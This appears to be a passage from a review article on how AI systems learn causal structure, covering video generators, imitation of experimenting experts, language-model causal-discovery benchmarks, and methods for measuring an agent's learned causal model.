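*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) found better transfer in a different setting. It trained Wan2.2, an existing video generator, on synthetic puzzles with written instructions. In one puzzle, a dot must collect a key and then reach the door of the same colour. Fixed rules score each generated video from 0 to 1.

| Training samples | Familiar kinds of task | New kinds of task |
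|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.412 | 0.329 |
| 50,000 | 0.576 | 0.522 |
| 200,000 | 0.767 | 0.611 |
| 500,000 | 0.760 | 0.610 |
| Humans | 0.960 | 0.988 |

Training nearly doubled the score on new kinds of task, but all of that gain came within the first 200,000 samples. The gap between scores on familiar and new tasks also grew, from 0.08 to 0.15. The paper concludes that more data from a fixed set of tasks is not enough for robust generalisation. It does not test whether a wider range of tasks would close the gap.

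The scores also reflect more than causal knowledge. After training, the model became much better at leaving the rest of the scene unchanged while making the requested change, which raises the score on many puzzles. Written instructions can make it hard to tell why a result is correct. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, a model may make an apple fall because it represents the scene's dynamics, or because the prompt says that the apple falls.

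### Physical information inside video models

A video generator may have learned more than its videos show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of three video generators. These models turn random noise into a video through many small steps, so the researchers ran the steps backwards from existing videos to recover the states that would have produced them. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from those states whether a video was physically possible.

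The probe was about 81 per cent accurate for the best of the three models, compared with 71 per cent for the same kind of probe on V-JEPA 2's features. Its accuracy was only 50 per cent, or chance level, when it received just the compressed video that the generator takes as input, so the useful information appeared during the model's own processing.

Esmati and colleagues also used Kang and colleagues' videos of balls in flight. Linear regressions recovered each ball's initial position almost perfectly, and its initial velocity with an R² of 0.88 to 0.99 (1 would be perfect). Position and velocity are the right variables for predicting the ball's path, but a model could represent velocity accurately without having learned how gravity changes it, because velocity is just the change in position between frames.

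Adding noise to parts of the network made the generated videos less plausible according to the probe. The parts with the largest effect were not those where the probe could most easily read plausibility, so a probe can find information in one place while the model depends more on another. Esmati and colleagues relied on earlier studies for evidence that such models produce videos that break physical laws. Their own results show that the model contains information about plausibility, but not that it uses this information as a physical law.

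### Applying a force and checking the response

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, tested whether video models respond correctly to a force. They adapted six pretrained video generators to show a lamp hanging from a ceiling that shakes in an earthquake. The models received the ceiling's movement, both as video and as numbers, along with a prompt that never changed. The training set contained 5,206 simulated 12-second videos, or about 17 hours in total. Before this training, none of the models could produce a normal swing.

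The 17 hours are interventional data, because the shaking came from recorded earthquakes, passed through simulated buildings, and nothing about the lamp influenced it.

Li and colleagues checked whether the models responded to the force by changing the shaking halfway through 24 unseen cases. They halved it, stopped it or switched it to a different pattern, which gave 63 tests. The model based on Wan2.2 followed the change accurately in 60 of them. Four other models succeeded in 53 to 63 tests each, and the weakest succeeded in 27.

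They then looked for three properties of a real pendulum, each of which accounts for less of the motion in the training videos:

| Property | Size in training, relative to the swing | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Swings most when the shaking matches its natural frequency | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Rises along an arc at both ends of the swing | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Takes longer per swing at larger angles | 0.74% | 5 of 6 |

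The percentages compare squared displacements. The third property follows from the formula

T ≈ Tₙ (1 + θ₀²/16)

where Tₙ is the period of very small swings and θ₀ is the largest angle in radians. With the smaller terms included, a swing of 60 degrees takes 7.1 per cent longer than one of 10 degrees.

Five models reproduced this when given two seconds of video of a real swing. Only the Wan model reproduced it from a single still frame, in three of four runs. The second most accurate model overall left a lamp released at 60 degrees hanging motionless in the air when given a still frame, but continued the swing correctly when given two seconds of motion. A still frame doesn't show velocity, so a model that has learned how a pendulum moves can still produce the wrong video because it infers the wrong starting state.

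Li and colleagues also trained two models on the same 17 hours without a pretrained video generator. On ordinary test cases, their errors were about half as large as the Wan model's, and they too learned the third property when given two seconds of motion. But they failed in unfamiliar scenes. When shown three lamps instead of one, both merged them into a single lamp in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training video. For lamps shorter or longer than any in training, the period should also fall outside the training range. The Wan model's did in all 36 tests, while the other two models' did in only 14 to 18.

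This comparison separates the two kinds of data better than the robot experiments do. The videos with a known force were enough to teach a model how the lamp responds, and the earlier video training let the model apply that knowledge in new scenes. This earlier training may also explain why Kang and colleagues' models imitated training examples while the Wan model did not. But the Wan model was much larger than the two trained from scratch, so its size may explain some of the difference.

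The training data left one cause ambiguous. The models received each lamp's length as a number, but a given lamp always appeared with the same number, so they could have predicted the period from either the image or the number. When Li and colleagues supplied a wrong length that corresponded to a 17 per cent change in the period, the Wan model's estimate changed by only 0.31 per cent. The model had correctly relied on the image, although nothing in the 17 hours of data showed that the image was the better input.

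Brief events were harder to reproduce. A version of the Wan model trained on a block that rocks and strikes the floor reproduced only 31 per cent of the loss of speed at each impact. If a robot depends on such a model, the model would need separate tests on contacts and collisions.

### Actions inferred from video

Some methods try to recover the missing actions from the video itself. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Genie world model uses an encoder and a decoder to extract actions from unlabelled videos. In a typical design, the encoder compares consecutive frames and summarises the change in a short code, called a latent action. The decoder then predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Because the code is too short to describe the whole image, training encourages the encoder to record changes that could not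 be predicted from the first frame. In a video game, that is often the player's last move.

AdaWorld, another system in Liu and colleagues' survey, uses latent actions during pretraining so that it can transfer an action from one setting to another. An agent can then explore the model's predictions by choosing latent action codes, even though the original videos were unlabelled.

The codes still have to be linked to the agent's real controls. A small set of recordings with known actions can do this, and can also train what Zhu calls an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action behind an observed change and could label a much larger collection of video. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) notes that video often doesn't show physical states or actions, so similar-looking changes may have different causes.

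Latent actions therefore reduce the number of action labels designers need, but they do not remove confounding. Suppose a model is trained on videos of the timer machine. If one code represents the button going down, the model will predict an 80 per cent chance that the light is on after that code. An agent that links the code to its own press will predict the same, even though its press has no effect on the light.

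## Learning about experiments from text and demonstrations

Most video shows what happened but has no record of actions, while some other passive data contain both. Laboratory notebooks, drug trial reports and programmers' accounts of finding bugs all describe what somebody changed and what happened next, so a person who reads them is learning passively from interventional data. An agent that stands beside a machine and only watches it is collecting its own data, but those data are observational.

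The distinction matters most for language models, which learn mainly by predicting human-written text, including many descriptions of experiments.

### The case against learning causes from text

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into association, intervention and counterfactuals, the three layers in the causal hierarchy theorem. He argues that a system that optimises any property of observed data stays at the level of association. For example, a shop cannot tell from its sales records what would happen if it doubled its price, because earlier price changes may have been confounded.

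This is correct for observational data. But Pearl also accepts that experiments can answer questions about interventions, and text contains the results of experiments. His argument therefore doesn't settle what a model can learn from reading about experiments.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accept that language models sometimes answer causal questions correctly, but attribute this to the models repeating causal claims from their training text. A person could discover that altitude affects temperature by taking measurements in many places, or could read it in Wikipedia. A model trained on that text can give the right answer without analysing any measurements. This doesn't violate the causal hierarchy theorem, because the text supplies the causal assumptions that measurements alone lack. Repetition would also explain wrong answers, since text contains false causal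 claims too.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this is true of all the models' causal successes. If they are right, a language model should fail on a system that nobody has written about.

### Copying a way of experimenting

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that a learner can acquire a method for discovering causes from passive data, then apply it to a new system. Suppose an expert demonstrates the same two-stage strategy on many systems, each with n variables:

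1. Force each variable in turn, and observe how the others respond.
2. Use those responses to choose the actions that best achieve a given goal.

The first stage is easy to copy because the sequence of actions is the same for every system. Once a clone has carried it out on a new system, its memory contains the information it needs about that system's causal structure. In the second stage, the clone predicts an action from the system's responses and a goal. It can therefore in principle succeed on a causal graph that never appeared in training, but in practice the network must copy the first stage correctly and generalise the second.

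For example, the demonstrations might cover a thousand machines with a button and a light. On each machine, the expert presses the button 67 times, then keeps pressing only if the light was on more than 65 per cent of the time. The demonstrations contain no information about how the next machine works, but a clone that follows the same routine can find out by testing it.

The simple routine relies on each variable having a separate effect. If two variables had an effect only in combination, the expert would also have to force both at the same time.

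### Tests on new causal links

Lampinen and colleagues tested the argument with five variables, A to E, and a new causal graph in every episode. Each action set one variable to 4 or −4. The agent had five steps to experiment, and only then found out which variable to maximise. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, to copy an expert that set each variable once and then took the best action.

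In training, D never affected E, even indirectly, although common causes could make the two correlate. In the tests, the goal was to make E large, and the strongest influence on E came through D. The network had a separate input and separate actions for each variable, so its design would not automatically transfer knowledge from one pair of variables to another. It still earned close to the maximum reward.

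A cruder strategy might have earned some of that reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E, or forcing the variable most strongly correlated with E. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of these rules.

Removing the experiments from both training and testing made performance much worse, even on familiar kinds of graph. Letting the agent observe the variables without intervening helped a little. An agent that has copied this strategy must therefore still be able to intervene after training.

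The agents also needed varied training graphs. With 1,277 training structures, they generalised well to the new links. With 428 they did less well, and with 195 they did poorly and showed signs of overfitting. The amount of data was not the constraint, because the agents never saw the same episode twice and each structure could appear with endlessly many effect sizes. However, the smaller sets also excluded more kinds of link. In the set of 195, for example, A never affected B, C or E. The results could therefore reflect either the number of structures or how much the test graphs differed from the training graphs.

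Testing every variable would be impractical in a large system, so a second experiment used ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode. A signal marked those five, and the expert tested only them. The agent then faced sets of five relevant variables that had never appeared together in training, with new links among them. It quickly learned to force each relevant variable once and leave the others alone. This shows that it could adapt its experiments to a cue, but it did not have to work out which variables were relevant.

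These graphs were all small and had no cycles, the agents had an unlimited supply of episodes, and the expert already knew how to experiment. Lampinen and colleagues expect that agents with some active training will generally develop more robust strategies. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes earlier tests with a "blicket detector", a machine that responds only to certain objects. Agents trained by cloning or reinforcement learning picked up the causal structures they had seen in training but failed on new ones. The paper also notes that GPT-3 and PaLM, two early language models, could not work out the causal structure from observations alone.

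### What explanations add

Text often both reports and explains the result of an experiment. Lampinen and colleagues studied the effect of such explanations in a simulated room of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent was rewarded for picking the object that was unique in one particular property. It could find out which property mattered by changing objects and then picking one up. Agents learned and generalised better when they were also trained to predict a written explanation of each result, for instance that the object was correct because it was uniquely square.

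In a separate task without experiments, the rewarded object in training was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the demonstrations fitted a rule based on any one of these properties equally well. Later, when a different object was unique in each property, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and agents that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

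The explanations resolved the confounding by adding information the demonstrations lacked. Agents learned different rules from the same demonstrations when the explanations differed, so they would presumably have learned a false rule just as readily from a false explanation.

Lampinen and colleagues also described the first task in words to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the reward depended on two of the three properties. The model then had to handle an episode in which the third property mattered. It succeeded when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, but not otherwise.

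The examples also had to show enough failed experiments. In one version, the expert tested colour, then shape, then texture, and stopped once it found the answer. If texture was the held-out property, the examples never showed the expert testing it, and the model did far worse.

### Experts with hidden knowledge

The expert in the five-variable task starts each episode without knowing the graph, and the log contains the experiments that determine its final action. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows what goes wrong when an expert knows something the log omits.

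In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. Somebody tells the expert where the prize is, but the log records only which box the expert opened and what was inside. The expert always wins, and opens each box half the time. A clone that doesn't know where the prize is will therefore choose at random, and will then be certain of winning:

- P(prize | box 1) = 1
- P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2

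The expert knows where the prize is, so its choice is evidence of the prize's location. The clone makes its choice without that knowledge, so it is wrong to treat its own choice as the same evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion. Unlike causal confusion in a fully observed task, it persists however much data the log contains.

The error can grow over repeated decisions. Suppose a gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. A clone pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. This loss should divide the odds that arm 3, rather than any other given arm, is the best by three. But the expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best, so a clone that treats its own pull as the expert's also multiplies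 the odds by six. The odds therefore double after a loss that should have lowered them.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls each for a clone that makes this mistake. In two of them, it ended up pulling a wrong arm most of the time. When the clone learned only from the results of its pulls, and not from its own choices of arm, it mostly pulled the best arm by the end of all three runs.

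The same problem can affect a language model, because it predicts each sentence partly from its own earlier ones. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant assistant that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu and keeps returning to this guess after a customer corrects it. The error should be small when the rest of the conversation reveals most of the hidden facts.

Their remedy is counterfactual teaching. The agent acts first, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals the action they would have taken. Training makes the agent more likely to choose that action. Like DAgger, this requires an expert to be available throughout training. A fixed log can't replace the expert, even if it contains every possible sequence of events. When the agent's action differs from the recorded one, the log doesn't show what would have followed given the same hidden fact.

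Someone who collects demonstrations for cloning should prefer experts who start with the same information as the learner and are recorded while they carry out their tests. An expert who already knows the answer may perform better, but leaves out the tests, which the clone most needs to copy.

### Learning to experiment through rewards

Agents can also learn to experiment without an expert. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network with memory on graphs of five variables, one of which was always hidden. In each episode, the agent had four steps to force variables to 5 and observe the others. The environment then forced one variable to −5, and the agent chose another and received that variable's value as its reward. Relying on correlations would mislead the agent, because forcing a variable does not change its causes.

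On 408 new graphs, agents that carried out experiments earned slightly more reward on average than agents that saw only observational data, though the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). The advantage was clear when the forced variable shared a hidden cause with another variable, which is when experiments are most necessary. Agents that chose their own experiments also earned significantly more than agents whose experiments were random. They had therefore learned which experiments were useful from rewards alone, even though the only positive rewards came after the experiments had ended.

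### Language models as experimenters

Four benchmarks from 2026 test whether language-model agents can discover an unfamiliar causal structure by acting. The benchmarks use artificial systems, so memorised facts about the real world help little.

- Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausaLab*, had agents adjust the properties of one crystal and then predict the resonance frequency of another.
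- Deb, Shah and Krishnan (2026), in *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark*, asked agents to recover a whole causal graph from observations and a limited number of interventions.
- Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, gave agents 15 experiments to repair a failing production system with about 25 controls, whose causal roles were random.
- Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Bench*, gave agents a budget for finding the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names.

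In the table, F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when an agent misses real arrows or reports false ones.

| Benchmark | Measure | Language models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | F1, six variables | GPT-5.2-high: 0.80 with observations and experiments | Same model with observations only: 0.47 |
| Deb and colleagues | F1, direction included | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.32; GPT-5.4: 0.23 | Classical algorithm: 0.43; random graphs: 0.24 |
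| Chen and colleagues | Fault repaired and explained | GPT-6 Astra: 43%; GPT-6.1 Sol: 32%; Claude Opus 5.5: 17% | Nine other models: lower, some 0% |
| Liu and colleagues | Exact set of direct causes | GPT-6 Astra: 100% | Two weakest models on a set of 15 systems: 13% and 33% |

GPT-6 Astra's perfect score is strong evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat causal facts. Its training data cannot have included descriptions of these systems, though it probably included a great deal about how to run experiments.

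Weaker models had more trouble designing experiments than interpreting them. To find direct causes, an agent has to change one variable while holding the others fixed. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of such controlled experiments, it found the exact set of causes in 14 of 15 systems. It did so in 9 when the experiments left the other variables free. When it had to design its own experiments to measure the effects in a known graph, it ran no controlled experiments.

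When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of interventions in systems with four variables, 90 per cent of its predictions were correct, compared with 48 per cent when it chose its own interventions. But the causal graphs it reported became less accurate. Interventional data can therefore help a model predict an outcome without helping it find the whole causal structure.

Even the strongest models struggled with more complicated repairs. GPT-6 Astra restored the system, with or without a correct explanation, in 53 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent for a simple procedure that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested the right controls in the right direction in 89 per cent of cases, but tried a working dose or combination in only half. No model repaired more than 6 per cent of the systems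 with two independent causes.

Some of these failures were due to memory. Agents in this benchmark normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. GPT-6 Astra repaired and explained the fault 56 per cent of the time when it could see the full history, up from 41 per cent.

Models also differ in how well they handle causes that work together. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* cites a 2025 study in which language-model agents reliably recognised when any one of several objects could activate a blicket detector, but failed when the detector needed a combination of objects. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 61 per cent of its 18 attempts at Chen and colleagues' systems in which two controls worked mainly in combination, while Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 3 per cent of its 60.

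### Does practice make language models better experimenters?

None of the four benchmark studies trained the models on its tasks, so their results do not show whether practice would help. Developers often give language models some interactive training before release, but the models also differ in size and in the text they learned from, so comparing their scores does not show how much that training contributed. The clearest evidence that practice can teach experimentation still comes from Dasgupta and colleagues' small networks.

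Liu and colleagues also tried giving three models a written five-step procedure. The models, which had never run a controlled experiment unprompted, then ran an average of between 2.7 and 4.5 per system. They found the exact causes in 87, 73 and 40 per cent of systems, all below GPT-6 Astra's score without the procedure.

A budget 125 times larger raised another agent's success rate from 17 to 78 per cent. Even then, the agent ran a controlled experiment in only 15 per cent of episodes, so most of the gain came from testing more variables. Yang and colleagues found that agents often stopped with about half of their interventions unused, and that those that failed tended to submit hypotheses that contradicted their own data. Adding a step to check the hypothesis against the data raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 48 to 60 per cent.

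*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) trains a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, directly to choose experiments. The model proposes four interventions at a time, and the method fine-tunes it on preferences between them. The prompt already includes the causal graph and the current error for each variable, so the model practises choosing experiments to measure known connections, which is easier than discovering which connections exist.

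## Measuring the causal model an agent has learned

Good training data make it possible for an agent to learn an accurate causal model, but they don't guarantee that it will. To check, a tester can compare the agent's causal graph with the true one, test the agent's predictions about new interventions, infer a model from its choices, or examine its neural network. An agent with a wrong model can still pass any of these tests.

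### Counting wrong arrows

If a learner produces a causal graph and the tester knows the true one, the usual measure of accuracy is the structural Hamming distance (SHD). This is the number of arrows we must add, delete or reverse to turn one graph into the other. SHD can be misleading because it treats every arrow as equally important.

Suppose the wired machine also has a fan and a thermometer, which are not connected to each other or to anything else. The true graph has one arrow, from the button to the light. One learner reverses that arrow. Another includes the correct arrow but adds false ones from the fan to the thermometer and from both to the light. Each learner estimates its probabilities from unlimited passive records, then decides whether to press the button. The reward is 1 if the light is on, minus 0.1 for each press.

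| Learned graph | SHD | Wrong effects (SID) | Predicted chance of light after a press | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One arrow, reversed | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct arrow and three false ones | 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The first learner concludes that pressing does nothing, so it never presses. The second finds that the light behaves the same whatever the fan and thermometer are doing, so its false arrows do no harm. Those arrows would matter with fewer records. If the fan and thermometer each have two equally common states, the second learner must split its records eight ways instead of two, which doubles the standard error of each estimate.

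The third column shows the structural intervention distance (SID), which Peters and Bühlmann introduced in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs* (2013). For every ordered pair of variables, it checks whether adjusting for the first variable's direct causes in the learned graph would give the first variable's true effect on the second. Their simulations suggest that reaching a low SID takes more samples than the SHD would imply. But *Evaluating Causal Models by Comparing Interventional Distributions* (2016) points out that SID does not penalise extra arrows.

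*Adjustment Identification Distance* (2024) extends the idea to other ways of choosing which variables to adjust for, and *Graph Distance Based on Cause-Effect Estimands with Latents* (2025) extends it to graphs with hidden variables. These measures change much more than SHD when a learner removes or reverses an important arrow. In an example from *Separation-based distance measures for causal graphs* (2024), a small change to a graph blocks every causal effect from the variables on one side to those on the other.

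SHD can also score a graph with no arrows as better than one that contains most of the real arrows. Suppose a system has 100 real arrows, and a learner finds 60 of them but adds 70 false ones. Its SHD is 110, whereas a graph with no arrows has an SHD of 100.

Some studies, such as *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026), compare equivalence classes instead of full graphs. This is fair because it doesn't penalise a learner for missing what can't be determined from the data. However, a learner with only the old button records could get a perfect score without determining whether the button controls the light, by drawing a line with no arrowhead between them.

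The choice of measure can also affect which method looks best. The method in *Learning Causal Structure from Pixels through Active Interventions* (2026) had a worse (higher) SHD than a rival method on two of the paper's tasks, but did better on other measures. In a separate controlled test, adding 1,800 records from interventions was enough to recover the true graph, while adding 1,800 observational records left six edges without a direction.

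### Predicting held-out interventions

Outside simulations, the true graph is rarely known. The tester can instead hold some interventions out of training and check whether the learner predicts their results. *PACER* (2026) does this for a dataset of interventions on genes, using the average absolute error and the negative log-likelihood, which is high when the model assigned a low probability to the observed results.

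Even a perfect causal model has an average negative log-likelihood above zero when outcomes are random. If the light comes on after 80 per cent of presses, a model that predicts 0.8 scores 0.500, and one that predicts 0.5 scores 0.693. The difference shows which model predicts better, but either score is hard to interpret alone. When the outcome is yes or no, absolute error can even be lower for the wrong model. A model that is certain the light will come on has an average error of 0.2, while one that gives the correct probability has an average error of 0.32.

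An average can also hide a serious mistake. If a model predicts nine interventions perfectly but gives a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.8 for the tenth, pressing the button, its average error is only 0.03. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both the average and the worst error over the held-out interventions, and suggests treating the worst error at a given experimental cost as the main result.

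Even the worst error covers only the interventions tested. If the tester only presses the button, a model of the signal machine and a model of the timer machine will make the same predictions. Forcing the light on would distinguish them, because the button would then be down 80 per cent of the time in the signal machine and 50 per cent in the timer machine. Li and colleagues' tests with changed shaking had the same limit, since they showed only how video models respond to that force.

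### Finding the point where an agent switches

Many agents output only actions, so there are no predictions to check. However, the point at which they switch decisions can reveal the probabilities they act on, as it does in Richens and Everitt's proofs. Suppose we offer the betting agent a choice between a sure 0.9 and a bet that pays 1 if the light is on. We tell it that somebody will force the light on with probability q, and will otherwise press the button. If p is the chance of light after a press, the bet is worth q + (1 − q)p on average. As q rises, an agent that maximises its expected reward switches to the bet at the point q* where this equals 0.9, so

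p = (0.9 − q*) / (1 − q*)

A switch at q = 0.5 implies that p is 0.8, as in the wired machine, and a switch at q = 0.8 implies that p is 0.5, as in the other two machines. If the agent bets even when q is 0, we learn only that it acts as if p were at least 0.9.

This calculation gives the probability the agent acts on, which may differ from the true probability. If the agent switches at 0.8 but the light comes on after 80 per cent of our own presses, the agent's model is wrong.

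If the agent's regret can be as high as δ, the estimate may differ from the true probability by up to δ/(1 − q*). With δ = 0.03, the error can be as large as 0.06 for a switch at 0.5 and 0.15 for a switch at 0.8. At that level of regret we could still tell the wired machine from the others, but we couldn't do so reliably if regret could exceed about 0.043.

If an agent always switches at the same point, we can locate q* to within 0.001 with ten questions by halving the remaining range each time. An imperfect agent may switch back and forth near that point, so Richens and Everitt draw q at random many times. In this example, we would estimate q* as the share of draws in which the agent declined the bet. With 1,000 draws and a true switch at 0.5, the standard error is about 0.016.

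We test whether the agent's model contains an arrow from the button to the light by repeating the procedure with the button forced up. Richens and Everitt's method adds the arrow only if the error ranges of the two probabilities do not overlap. If those ranges are correct, the method never adds a false arrow, but it misses weak effects.

They tested a simple version of the method on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, an arrow from one to the other, and a choice between two decisions. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within its permitted regret. Even when that regret was 30 per cent of the usual difference in value between the two decisions, the method found the arrow's direction about 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They gave the method the agent's utility function, and with only two variables,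 errors could not spread along longer chains.

This calculation requires knowing the agent's utility. Suppose the agent switches at 0.5 but, unknown to us, its reward includes a bonus of 0.1 for betting. The correct calculation is then (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6, not 0.8. Levine's point that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goal and model therefore applies even to a single bet.

### Extracting a model from longer goals

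Richens and colleagues use a similar method on agents that pursue sequences of goals. As in Nayebi's tests, the tester can have the agent choose between getting a result at most k times in n attempts and getting it more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches its choice shows how likely the agent considers the result.

For example, with ten attempts, a perfect agent that knows the light comes on after 80 per cent of presses would choose "more than k" for every k from 0 to 7, and "at most k" from 8 upwards. Nayebi's formula for the estimate takes the number of values of k for which the agent chooses "more than k", subtracts a half, and divides by n, which gives (8 − 0.5)/10 = 0.75. With 100 attempts, the same agent would switch at 80 and the estimate would be 0.795. If the agent acts partly at random, the tester adds up its probabilities of choosing "more than k" instead of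 counting.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified extraction algorithm on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on random trajectories of different lengths, then measured the longest goals each agent could handle with an average regret of at most 0.04. The average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the length of those goals, so models extracted from agents that could handle goals four times as long had about half the error.

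Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The low average error shows that extraction can work anyway, at least in a small environment that the agent observes fully. But an environment of this size has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so extraction with goals of length 50 would require on the order of 100,000 questions.

The method can also underestimate an agent's knowledge. If the agent has an accurate model but plans badly, its choices will make the model look worse than it is.

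### Testing whether a model tracks the true state

Sequence models, such as language models, learn to predict the next item in a sequence. A common test of what they have learned is whether each prediction is legal, such as a valid move in a game. Passing this test can be very weak evidence. For example, in a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the grid is full, a model that picks a column at random would make a legal move from over 99 per cent of positions.

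*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed two stricter tests for systems with a finite number of states and known rules. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies continuations that are possible from one but not the other.

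They trained models on taxi directions in Manhattan, where the state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. The three training sets contained shortest routes, shortest routes under varying traffic, and random walks, in which the taxi took random turns.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location readable from the network | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
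|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

All three models almost always made legal turns, and the shortest-route model found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time. But when random turns replaced 10 per cent of its choices, it rarely completed a valid route. The varying-traffic model was larger and trained on about 14 times as much data, but did no better. The random-walk model was the same size as the varying-traffic model and trained on less than three times as much data, so the random turns in its training data probably account for most of its advantage.

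Even the random-walk model failed the compression test half the time. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the model's routes, the map contained physically impossible streets. They also added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate and reconstructed a map from those. That second map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors alone don't explain the flaws in the model's map.

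The results for Othello, a board game, were similar. A model trained on artificial games passed both tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly on them and failed immediately when forced to make unexpected moves. The two models had scored about equally on the older tests.

These tests require an exact description of the true states, and the results depend on how small a probability counts as ruling out a continuation. They also test whether a model tracks a state, not whether it has learned what causes what. A model could pass them in a system where nobody intervenes and still predict the effects of an intervention incorrectly.

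In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how models apply their knowledge to new tasks. They trained each model further on many small artificial datasets in which the answer depended only on the true state. A model that had learned to organise its inputs by state should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same state, and usually different answers for sequences that lead to different states.

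In Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An identical network not trained on the games scored 0.71 and 0.84. For the four other network designs, training on games raised the first score but lowered the second.

The trained models tended to merge boards with the same legal moves. Their training did not require them to tell those boards apart, since they only had to predict legal moves. Models with better scores also did better on new tasks that depended on the board, such as working out which player had more pieces.

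In another test, a model trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary motion predicted positions almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems, but it recovered Newton's law when applied to a model given the true masses, positions and velocities. The first model therefore did not readily apply Newtonian mechanics to a new task, though it may still have contained some of the relevant information.

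### Reading and editing a network's activations

Probes, like those that Esmati and colleagues trained on video generators, can read information from a network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) even if the network doesn't rely on it. High probe accuracy can therefore be misleading. A probe could read the taxi's location from the first taxi model's activations 91 per cent of the time, but that model passed the compression test only 10 per cent of the time.

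The result also depends on how the tester describes the state. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Neel Nanda and others in which probes on an Othello model gave different results depending on whether the researchers labelled pieces by colour or by whether they belonged to the player to move. Richens and colleagues say it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent or the probe, because the tester trains the probe on labelled examples.

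Editing the activations is a stronger test. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues changed an Othello model's internal record of the board. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for boards that could not have occurred in its training games, so it was using that record to predict moves.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of success by transplanting activations from one input to another. For example, a language model might be asked whether an item's price is between 5 and 10 dollars. If the price is 12, the answer is no. The tester then copies in the activations thought to represent "below the upper limit" from another question where that was true. If these are the right activations, the answer should change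 to yes. The score is the share of such transplants that produce the predicted answer.

They then used these internal variables to predict whether the model would answer correctly in unfamiliar conditions, such as when prices were in lira instead of dollars. Across five kinds of task, their best method improved the average score for distinguishing correct from incorrect answers by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods, which relied on the model's confidence or on ordinary probes. However, the tester must first have a correct hypothesis about how the network solves the task, and for some tasks researchers have identified only part of the process.

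A successful edit does not show that the network's causal model is right. Suppose a network learns from the timer machine's records to predict the light from the button. If we edit its activations from "button up" to "button down", its predicted chance of light will rise from 0.2 to 0.8. The edit shows that the network uses the button's state, but pressing the real button does not affect the light.

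Richens and colleagues also warn that this method can be circular. It counts an agent as having a world model if the agent adapts correctly when that model is edited, but assuming the agent can adapt correctly to interventions already means assuming it has a causal model.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | How a wrong model can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHD | The learned graph and the true graph | Establishing the true graph | Its one wrong arrow is the important one |
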